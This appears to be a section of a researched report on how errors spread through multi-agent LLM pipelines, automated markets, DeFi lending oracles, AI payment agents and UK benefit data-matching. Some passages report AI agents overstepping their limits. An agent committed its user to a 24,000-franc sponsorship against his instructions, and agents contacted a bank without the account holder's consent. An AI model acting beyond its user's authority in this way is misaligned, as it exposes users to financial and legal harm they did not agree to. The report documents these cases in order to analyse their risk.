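Adding agents can also reduce errors. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and standardised exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planner's error rate ranged from under 1% for Gemini on programming to 40% for GPT-4o on exam questions. Barrak found that this rate was the strongest predictor of failure.

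*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Barrak's study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. Barrak reports repair rates of only 1% to 10%, but these are probably shares of all answers, not of the wrong ones, because the accuracy figures imply much more repair. When GPT-4o planned, Claude executed and Gemini reviewed, about 40% of GPT-4o's initial answers to the exam questions were wrong, but only 9% of the final answers were. Gemini working alone got just under 8% wrong, so the chain did no better than its best member.

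Chains in which one model filled all three roles barely reduced the error rate on the logic questions. GPT-4o's error rate started and ended at 29%, Claude's fell from 22% to 20%, and Gemini's stayed at 15%. Correlated errors would produce this pattern. On exam questions, however, three copies of GPT-4o cut the error rate from 40% to 23%.

Barrak's largest improvement came from structured hand-offs, which raised the accuracy of three copies of Claude on programming questions from 61% to 98%. Claude's planners already got 96% right in the structured version, so most of the gain came before the first hand-off.

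*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Single agents and teams had equal computing budgets. In the simplest team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them.

| Design | Average success | Error amplification |
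|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Debate between agents | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The 17.2 estimates how much extra computing work came from failures of coordination, not how much more often separate agents failed. The separate agents failed in 63.0% of tasks and the single agents in 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other measures such as efficiency, error amplification did not significantly predict success. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its model of undetected errors, but neither figure measures the share of errors that get through.

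How well a team of agents did compared with a single agent depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while others looked at regulation and operations, and a central coordinator raised performance by 81%. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Designs in which agents checked each other's work reduced factual errors by 23% on average, and by 31% in finance, where numerical answers are easier to verify. But the design with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents had more numerical errors than a single agent, because rounding errors passed from one agent to another.

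Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded in more than about 45% of tasks. They used models from 2025 and earlier, so teams of agents may help less with today's stronger models.

The reviewer's responsibilities also matter. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review one another's modules did not reliably make teams as safe as single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole program and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this made the teams as safe as the single agents.

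## Wrong prices and false news in automated markets

A wrong market price reaches everyone at once, whereas the error in the invoice case passed through a few organisations in turn. When many trading programs and lenders have rules that depend on that price, it can set off thousands of orders within seconds, and those orders can then move the price.

This feedback loop starts when a wrong price or a false headline appears and programs that trade on it automatically place sell orders. A large sale uses up the buyers at the current price, and the rest goes to buyers offering less, so the market price falls. The lower price crosses other programs' thresholds, such as a fund's instruction to sell after a 5% fall, and their orders push it down again. A program that checks the market price at that point will find a real fall, even though the original price or headline was wrong.

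Suppose a false report pushes a price down by 2%, and every fall of 1% triggers sales that push the price down by another 0.5%. The successive falls are 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, for a total of about 4%. In general, an initial fall of *x* grows to x / (1 − m), where *m* is the further fall that each 1% sets off. If *m* is 0.8, the same 2% fall grows to about 10%. As with branching errors, the slide dies out by itself only if *m* is below 1. Otherwise it continues until the sellers run out, buyers step in or the exchange halts trading. Buyers who think the price is too low reduce *m*, which is why most false reports do not cause a crash.

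### The flash crash and Knight Capital

The best-known loop of this kind occurred on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. It began with a large automated sale rather than a wrong price. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the sale. In an already nervous market, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

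High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. The firm had in effect used volume as a proxy for the market's capacity to absorb sales. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, until a five-second trading halt gave buyers time to return.

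The regulators' account of how the crash began remains disputed. The exchange that ran the futures market objected that the firm's sales were a small part of the total. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to spoofing (placing orders that he intended to cancel), including on the day of the crash. The reports of how selling led to more selling do not depend on whether the firm's sales or Sarao's orders mattered more.

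Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a simpler fault. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The signal that activated the new function on seven servers activated an obsolete function on the eighth, where the part of the program that should have detected when an order was complete no longer worked. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares.

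Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because the same signal then activated the obsolete function on those servers too. The 2010 and 2012 events both involved fixed trading rules, with no language model choosing the orders.

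### A false headline about tariffs

False news can start the loop even when every price feed is working correctly. On 7 April 2025, shares were falling after the US government announced new tariffs. Accounts on the social network X posted that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had not said this. When asked about a pause in a television interview that morning, he had said that the president would decide.

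The business channel CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and the news agency Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 went from a loss to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the report. CNBC later said it had aired unconfirmed information, and Reuters withdrew its story. Each repetition made the claim look better supported, as the empty mailing-list file did in the AI Village, although every version came from the same misreading.

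Some trading firms use programs that read headlines and place orders faster than a person could read them. However, price data alone does not show which orders came from these programs and which came from people who saw the banner. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast false news can move a market, but weaker evidence of how much of the move was automated. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs, but anyone who had bought at the top on 7 April and sold after the denial had already lost money.

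### How a price can take someone's collateral

A *lending protocol* is a set of programs on a blockchain that makes loans without a bank. Borrowers deposit an asset as *collateral*, which the protocol can take if the debt exceeds a set percentage of the collateral's value. Suppose that percentage is 80%, and someone deposits a token worth $2,200 and borrows $1,500. The limit on the debt is then $1,760. If the token falls to $1,850, the limit drops to $1,480, which is less than the debt, so the protocol can take the collateral.

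The protocol then permits *liquidation*, in which anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more. Automated programs, or bots, compete to do this because the difference is profit. Liquidation protects the depositors who fund the loans by recovering their money while the collateral still covers the debt. If it comes too late, the protocol or its depositors must absorb the unpaid remainder, called *bad debt*.

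All of this depends on a *price feed*, often called an oracle, which brings outside prices into the blockchain. Borrowers with sound loans lose their collateral when the feed prices it too low. If the price is too high, people can borrow more than their collateral is worth and leave the lenders with the loss.

### Moonwell, February 2026

Moonwell is a lending protocol that accepts cbETH, a token representing ether that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To price cbETH in dollars, a feed had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, about $1,960, which gives roughly $2,200. An update to Moonwell's feeds that took effect on 15 February 2026 left out the multiplication. The feed then reported the price of cbETH as about $1.12, according to the Moonwell post-mortem quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

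The cbETH backing users' loans immediately appeared almost worthless. Bots could repay about $1 of debt and take a token worth $2,200, according to a CoinDesk article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. By the first count, they seized 1,096 cbETH. Some users also exploited the error by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH at its false price, according to the anonymous account in Rekt's *Moonwell*.

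Moonwell's risk manager noticed within four minutes and cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to almost nothing. This stopped the second group but not the bots, which could still liquidate existing loans. Correcting the price required five days of voting and mandatory delay. The delay was meant to keep bad changes like this one from taking effect, and nobody had authority to shorten it for the correction.

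A Moonwell developer submitted the update with Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. Once the faulty feed was live, every later step followed a fixed rule, and no AI model set the price or ordered the liquidations. The security auditor Pashov wrote on X that Claude had written vulnerable code that led to the loss, and asked whether this was the first hack of a "vibe-coded" contract (one written by an AI model and accepted with little inspection), as ITC.ua's *Ошибка в коде от ИИ Claude Opus 4.6 стоила DeFi-протоколу Moonwell* reports. Pashov later softened the criticism, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. He said that even senior developers could have made the mistake, and faulted the project for its weak testing.

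The softer version fits the public evidence better. Rekt blames the AI for the error, but the changes it attributes to Claude are small repairs and checks that do not include the missing multiplication. One check required only that the price be greater than zero, so a price of $1.12 would pass. Claude evidently did not flag the fault, but neither did the human reviewers or Copilot, a second AI tool that reviewed the code, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favour of the update. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy pointed out that an automated test comparing the price with a plausible range would have caught the error, whoever wrote the code. None of the four rounds of approval included that comparison, so they added little protection.

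### What Moonwell's users lost

Published totals for the loss differ because they measure different things. The $1.78 million figure is bad debt, the loans left unpaid once the collateral was gone. Moonwell's recovery plan, published days later, put the net losses of 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million, as reported in MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026). Moonwell calculated those losses by valuing the seized cbETH at $2,200 per token and subtracting the debt that the bots had repaid.

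Adding the two figures would count some of the money twice. For example, a bot repays $1 of the debt of the borrower who deposited a $2,200 token and borrowed $1,500, then takes the token, gaining $2,199. The recovery plan records a borrower loss of $2,199, and the protocol's accounts record $1,499 of bad debt. But the borrower still has the $1,500 and now has little reason to repay it. If they keep it, they lose $700 and the lenders lose the other $1,499.

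Rekt divides the bad debt by asset. About $1.03 million was owed in cbETH, apparently by the users who borrowed it cheaply, and about $0.75 million was owed in other tokens, apparently by the liquidated borrowers. If that division is right, the total loss was about $3.7 million ($2.68 million plus $1.03 million), not the $4.5 million you get by adding all the bad debt to the $2.68 million.

The number of tokens also needs adjusting, because 1,096 cbETH at $2,200 each are worth only $2.41 million, less than the borrowers' net loss. The plan's figure implies that bots took at least 1,218 cbETH. The plan covers liquidations up to 18 February, so it probably includes seizures after the first count.

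Moonwell proposed to pay the borrowers about $310,000 at once and the remaining $2.37 million from future revenue. It reached a third round of repayments in August, according to a headline carried by FXEmpire. Later that month, The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base* reported that Moonwell users were still arguing over who should fund the repayments. Six months after the error, some depositors whom the bots had not liquidated still could not withdraw their cbETH.

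Moonwell had already been harmed by an inflated price in November 2025. After a hack at another protocol, Balancer, one of Moonwell's price feeds valued a single token at about 1.65 million ether, and an attacker's borrowing left $3.7 million of bad debt. Moonwell lost money again in August 2026, when an attacker borrowed against MAMO, a thinly traded token, after driving up its market price. This was the protocol's fourth such incident in a year (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). A test for missing multiplications would not have helped in August, because the inflated price came from real trades.

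### Aave's protective limit, March 2026

Aave, a larger lending protocol, had a safeguard against prices that were too high. Some of its users deposit wstETH, another token for locked-up ether, whose value in ether rises slowly as rewards accumulate. Aave capped the exchange rate so that an attacker could not inflate it suddenly:

cap = reference rate × (1 + allowed yearly growth × years since the reference date)

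On 10 March 2026, an automated program called a risk agent updated the reference rate and date, but the new rate was too low for the new date (Chaos Labs, 2026, *Post-Mortem*). Chaos Labs, which ran the agent, wanted to replace the stored rate of 1.1572 with the rate from seven days earlier, 1.2282. Another safeguard limited increases to 3% every three days, so the rate rose only to 1.1919, but the agent still set the date to seven days earlier. The formula therefore added one week's growth to a rate that was too low and produced a cap of about 1.1939, roughly 2.85% below the true exchange rate.

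That small error set off about $26 million of liquidations in 34 accounts. Aave lets people borrow a larger share of their collateral's value when the collateral and the loan are closely related, as wstETH and ether are. Only borrowers within about 3% of their limit were at risk, but some of them had very large loans.

Bots on Aave liquidated roughly ten times as much collateral as those on Moonwell, but they had to pay nearly full value for it. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) put users' losses at about 512 ether, or about 4% of the value of the seized tokens, and the next day proposed refunding them in full. Recoveries, including a negotiated return from one of the traders who had profited, cut Aave's cost to about 317 ether. Aave had no bad debt because the collateral was still worth more than the loans. Aave also avoided Moonwell's five-day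 wait because an authorised group could reset the rate by hand.

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a review by another of Aave's risk advisers, noted that this was the new agent's first update. The mistake was entirely predictable from the system's rules, and a simulation comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate would have exposed it. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but described the fault as a rare case, possible only because the stored rate was more than a year old. The normal weekly change is under 0.1%, but this update needed a 6.1% jump. Both explanations can be true, since the old rate made the error possible and the missing comparison let it reach borrowers.

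Some Aave users asked for a way to pause liquidations after a suspicious fall in price. Chaos Labs replied that this could weaken the cap, which sometimes has to sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. Leaving old reference rates in place was also risky. In April 2026, LlamaRisk listed 21 caps on Aave that had drifted too far above current rates, some with reference dates more than 800 days old. The loosest cap allowed a token's exchange rate to rise by 52% before it took effect, which would have left ample room for an attack like the one that hurt Moonwell in November.

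There is no evidence that forced sales drove down the wider market in either the Moonwell or the Aave case. The damage came from applying one wrong price to many loans, without the full feedback loop of 2010. A similar error at a much larger lender could also set off that loop if bots sold the collateral they seized faster than buyers could absorb it.

### Would similar AI models trade alike?

Financial regulators worry that AI could strengthen such loops by making many firms act alike. For example, 20 funds might hold the same share and each sell after it falls by a certain amount. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 1% to 20%, a false report that causes a 2% fall makes two of them sell. If they all rely on models that set the threshold at 2%, the same report makes all 20 sell, leaving none of them to buy.

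The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, warned in 2024 that common models and data could make trading more correlated and worsen market stress. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made a similar argument in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025, and added that advanced trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. Neither body traced an actual crash to similar AI models.

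There is also little data for measuring the danger. In October 2025, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* found that most authorities were at an early stage of tracking firms' use of AI. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That low share made an AI-driven cascade less likely at the time, but it is a poor guide to late 2026, when agents can do far more without supervision.

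In one experiment, by contrast, language models followed the crowd less often than people did. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, had the models play a trading game that earlier researchers had used with people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). Each player received a private hint about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. The models relied more on their own hints than people did, although they would herd when instructions to maximise profit made that the best strategy.

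The game tests whether models copy one another, but models can also act alike without copying. Players in the game received separate hints, whereas trading models in a real market often process the same headline. If they misread it in the same way, they can all place the same mistaken order, even if each ignores the others' trades. The correlated errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues found make this plausible, but their evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. To estimate the risk in markets, regulators would need to know which models firms use, how much money each one controls and how similarly they respond to the same false report.

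## Payments made by AI agents

A wrong payment by a personal AI agent usually affects only one user's money at first, unlike a wrong market price. The harm depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the payment.

### How an agent comes to move money

The customer first gives the agent permission, usually as a goal with some limits, such as buying a good laptop for under $500. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US trade group for retail banks, notes that the customer authorises such a purchase in advance and takes no part when it happens. The customer therefore agrees to pay before knowing the seller or the exact price.

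The agent also needs credentials, and some people give it their bank username and password. Meta's agent Muse connects through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and other services. Many customers give Plaid their bank login or approve the connection on the bank's own site, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

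Card companies are testing narrower credentials for AI agents. Lupa.cz's *Nakupování umělou inteligencí si v Česku otestovaly Mastercard a ČSOB* describes a Czech trial in which a customer saved a Mastercard with an online merchant, set the terms of the purchase and passed a biometric check. The agent then used a token, which stands in for the real card number, to buy a coffee tasting. Cryptocurrency payments use a private key as the credential, and a program that holds the key can usually spend everything in the wallet.

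To pay, the agent makes a tool call with an amount and a recipient. The bank or card network checks that the credentials are valid and the money is available. It normally can't see the user's instructions, so it can't tell whether the agent has followed them. The money then moves to the recipient's bank or wallet, a step called *settlement*.

### Cards, bank transfers and blockchains

Card payments are the easiest to reverse, even after settlement. If the customer disputes a charge, the card issuer can take the money back from the merchant in a *chargeback*. The card networks' rules allow this for reasons such as processing errors and goods that never arrive.

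Bank transfers are harder to undo. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted in nearly identical form, lets a customer cancel a wire transfer by reaching the bank before it accepts the order. After that, under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, the customer can cancel only if the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it. If software accepts the order within seconds, a customer whose agent pays at night has no real chance to cancel in time.

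Before AI agents, the same problem arose with Zelle, a US service for instant payments between people. Scammers exploited its speed and irreversibility, and years of disputes followed over who was responsible, according to Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

Usually no institution can cancel a blockchain payment, so a user who wants the money back has to ask the recipient to return it. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will choose new payment systems, some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the protections of cards. To save a small fee, an agent could give up its user's right to a refund without the user knowing.

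### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency worth about $450,000 by mistake. Its developer, Nik Pash of OpenAI, explained the mistake in a post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and the freedom to spend as it liked. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. When people on X begged for money, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to them and posted a mocking reply.

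One morning Pash found that the agent had stopped working. A tool name in its conversation history exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters, so the provider rejected every request. OpenClaw, the open-source software the agent ran on, normally prompts an agent to save important facts to a file before a long conversation is shortened, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

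The agent recovered its routine from these logs, but not the fact that its wallet already held about 52 million tokens. Soon afterwards, someone asked for 4 units of the cryptocurrency Solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it. At that day's price, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 1,500 times as many as it meant to.

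The agent understood the request and read the balance correctly, but it was wrong about where the tokens had come from, so a check on the number's format would not have caught the error. The post-mortem does not support either of two other published explanations. Many press accounts blamed a misplaced decimal point, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, blames a misread request.

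The agent could have avoided the mistake by recording its balance before the purchase and sending only the increase. This check would have worked even after the crash because it does not depend on the agent's memory. Better memory would have been a weaker safeguard, since strangers can add tokens to a wallet at any time.

The $450,000 is a paper value. Anyone who sold 5% of a new token's supply at once would probably have driven the price down and received much less. Pash also recovered much of the money because the blunder attracted publicity, people traded the token, and the agent's wallet earned a fee on each trade. The wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. A company whose agent emptied its payroll account could not expect to recover its money this way.

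### A promise of 24,000 francs

An agent can cost its user money without making a payment. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent to arrange a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos before he went to bed. Overnight, the agent messaged people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. Against Heyneman's instructions, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship, according to a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *AI agents* (2026). Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

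Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict (CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*). A chargeback could not have helped Heyneman, because no money had moved when the agent made the promise. An approval step would have stopped the agent from sending the message, but a card spending cap would not have.

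Two agents could also make such a deal with each other. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that most US states have a law that allows programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms.

### Agents in bank accounts

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found AI agents they had not approved operating inside customers' accounts. In many cases, the customers had given the agents their passwords. Some agents also appeared to go beyond their instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder.

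Mills said that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* also notes that the reports do not establish any financial losses. The reports are evidence that banks have less control over who logs in, but they do not yet show that agents are sending customers' money to the wrong people.

Several banks responded by blocking agents. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for the bank and its clients. Citigroup does not let agents log in, but it allows read-only access through approved data services, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Charles Schwab also blocks agents. Its chief executive said the number of blocked attempts each week was in the "tens and twenties", which suggests the problem there was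 still small. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

The technology investor David Sacks replied that customers who share passwords with agents may be breaking their bank's terms, but that this is not a cyberattack. He wanted banks to support such agents, and suggested read-only access for banks that want to limit them. However, a bank may struggle to tell a customer's agent from an intruder, because both can log in with the right password. If the bank mistakes the agent for an intruder and freezes the account, that error can itself start a cascade.

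### Who bears the loss under US law

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a checking account and tells it to pay a plumber $200, and it sends $2,000. The main rule for such accounts is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It limits what customers can lose through unauthorised transfers, but generally does not cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to.

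The official commentary in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority a customer gave them. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If the same rule applies to an AI agent, the customer bears the whole $1,800 overpayment. The customer would also have to tell the bank, not just the agent, to stop in order to shift the loss from any later payments.

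Customers can lose far more to a faulty AI agent than to a stolen debit card, even if they were careful with the agent and careless with the card. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that customers lose at most $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft. The bank cannot raise that limit for carelessness, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

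Lawyers disagree about how clear the rule is. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq calls the question between customer and bank largely settled in the bank's favour, while the Consumer Bankers Association treats it as open. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software, but this may not help the customer. If the agent is only a tool, the customer arguably made the transfer, and if the company behind the agent is the "person", the customer gave that company access. The customer has a better case if a criminal hijacks the agent, because transfers by someone who obtained the credentials through fraud count as unauthorised. The outcome is less clear if the criminal tricks the agent into paying without ever getting the password.

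The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is authorised if the person had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so a purchase by an agent that goes beyond its instructions may count as authorised. But a customer can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. According to the Mondaq analysis, the merchant usually bears the loss in these disputes. That gives a customer who dislikes the agent's choice a reason to report a failed delivery.

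Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers business payments and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code for each order. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. In the invoice case, the company would have little claim against its bank for the $487,000 and would have to recover the money from the supplier.

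### Banks' terms and card-network rules

Banks are also changing their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, which took effect on 24 November 2026, lets the bank treat requests from a customer's AI tool as if the customer had made them. The Blaze (2026) reports that Citi also makes customers responsible for their agents' mistakes. However, Benton notes that a bank cannot use a contract to increase a customer's liability for transfers that Regulation E counts as unauthorised. The new terms therefore matter most where the law is unclear, such as when an agent exceeds its instructions.

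The card networks have placed duties on the companies that provide agents. Visa requires them to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records of each transaction. A provider that complies will probably avoid network fines, but the Mondaq analysis warns that customers can still sue it for exceeding its authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also records what each party saw. These records can help to settle what happened, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they don't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

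In April 2026, American Express promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The promise covers only specified agents, whose identity the company verifies at the time of purchase. In November, Kiplinger described American Express as the only credit card provider with such protection. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood, a US brokerage, leaves the risk with the customer, although its accounts for agents keep the money separate and include limits and an off switch.

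### Should the customer pay?

The case for making customers pay is that they choose the agent, write its instructions and can withdraw its access. The bank does none of this and may not know an agent is involved. If banks had to refund every purchase a customer called a mistake, some customers would blame the agent for purchases they simply regretted. Banks would also have more reason to block all agents, including those that work well.

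Customers cannot inspect or repair the model. The provider can, but it has less reason to if someone else pays for the errors. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that agents often guess when they should stop and ask. A provider that had to refund customers for bad guesses would have a financial reason to make its agent ask more often.

Customers could try to recover their losses from the provider, but participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many would do so over small sums. Legal costs can be high, and many providers' terms require arbitration and restrict class actions. The association argues that limits on customers' losses helped electronic payments spread by making people trust such payments. It has an interest in this debate, because its member banks would benefit if AI developers took on more of the responsibility.

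It seems fairest to make the provider pay when its agent breaks a clear instruction, as in the plumber example. The provider is best placed to prevent that error, and a record of the instruction would prove the error occurred. Responsibility is harder to assign when the instruction is vague. In an example from the Mondaq analysis, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the customer's stated conditions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The record would show that the agent did what the customer asked, but any experienced traveller would have known not to buy the ticket.

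## Stopped benefits and false debts

Someone who wrongly loses a government benefit may find out only when the money fails to arrive, and may then have to prove they were entitled to it. The agency can also demand back what it has already paid, creating a debt that other organisations help to collect. The best-documented cases come from the UK, Michigan and Australia. All three schemes relied on data matching and fixed rules rather than AI.

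### The child benefit pilot

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending, partly because some people had moved abroad without telling it. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, is the fullest account of HMRC's attempt to find these people.

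In a 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline data and returned about 4,300 people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew the data had gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a journey abroad. The pilot also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that a match could be grounds for an enquiry but not proof of where someone lived.

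Experienced HMRC staff therefore checked each match against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They dropped the 12% of matches in which the claimant had evidently kept a job in the UK, and those payments continued. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining claimants, immediately suspended their payments and asked for proof of residence.

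HMRC found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and took the result as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 39%, or 1,411 families, were entitled to the money they had stopped receiving. The pilot measured how well travel data identified ineligible claimants, but not how the suspensions affected these families.

### The rollout

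HMRC began the full scheme in August 2025 and expanded it quickly from mid-September. It had planned to use staff who had investigated tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Judging from payroll records whether someone really works in the UK takes some skill. HMRC considered this check too complicated for the temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the payments had stopped. Staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025 without a formal risk assessment, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole.

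The travel search also went from covering the previous 12 months to covering the previous five years. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and nobody noticed until the rollout was under way. The longer search could flag a family over an old holiday, or even a trip a parent took before the child was born.

By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The source error was usually a missing record of a return journey or a record of a departure that never took place. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes two women whom airline data wrongly recorded as leaving the country. One did not board her plane because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and the other missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

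The process began when a match passed the few remaining checks. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. However, the procedure called for staff to suspend payments as soon as an enquiry opened, and they no longer had the payroll evidence that might have led them to drop the case.

The claimant then had a month to prove that they lived in the UK. In its letter, HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from a family doctor. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions, which HMRC had not tested on anyone. If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit and could calculate an overpayment to recover. Some families said they received repayment demands.

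Northern Ireland had the worst results. Many people there fly from Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border where nobody records their arrival. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated, 744 were eligible, a false positive rate of 90%, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). A senior HMRC official told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, too few for the pattern to stand out in the overall results.

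### How HMRC noticed and what it changed

Claimants had a month to reply, which also delayed the warning signs. HMRC opened 1,438 enquiries in the week of 15 September, and the weekly number kept rising until late October, while many families were still reading the letter or collecting documents. Calls rose sharply in October, and by the middle of the month HMRC knew that it had to act, but it still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the highest weekly total of the rollout, before it stopped at the end of the month.

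HMRC's performance figures were little help in spotting the problem. HMRC counted ineligible claims and losses prevented, but it had no target or direct measure for how it treated eligible families. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise either.

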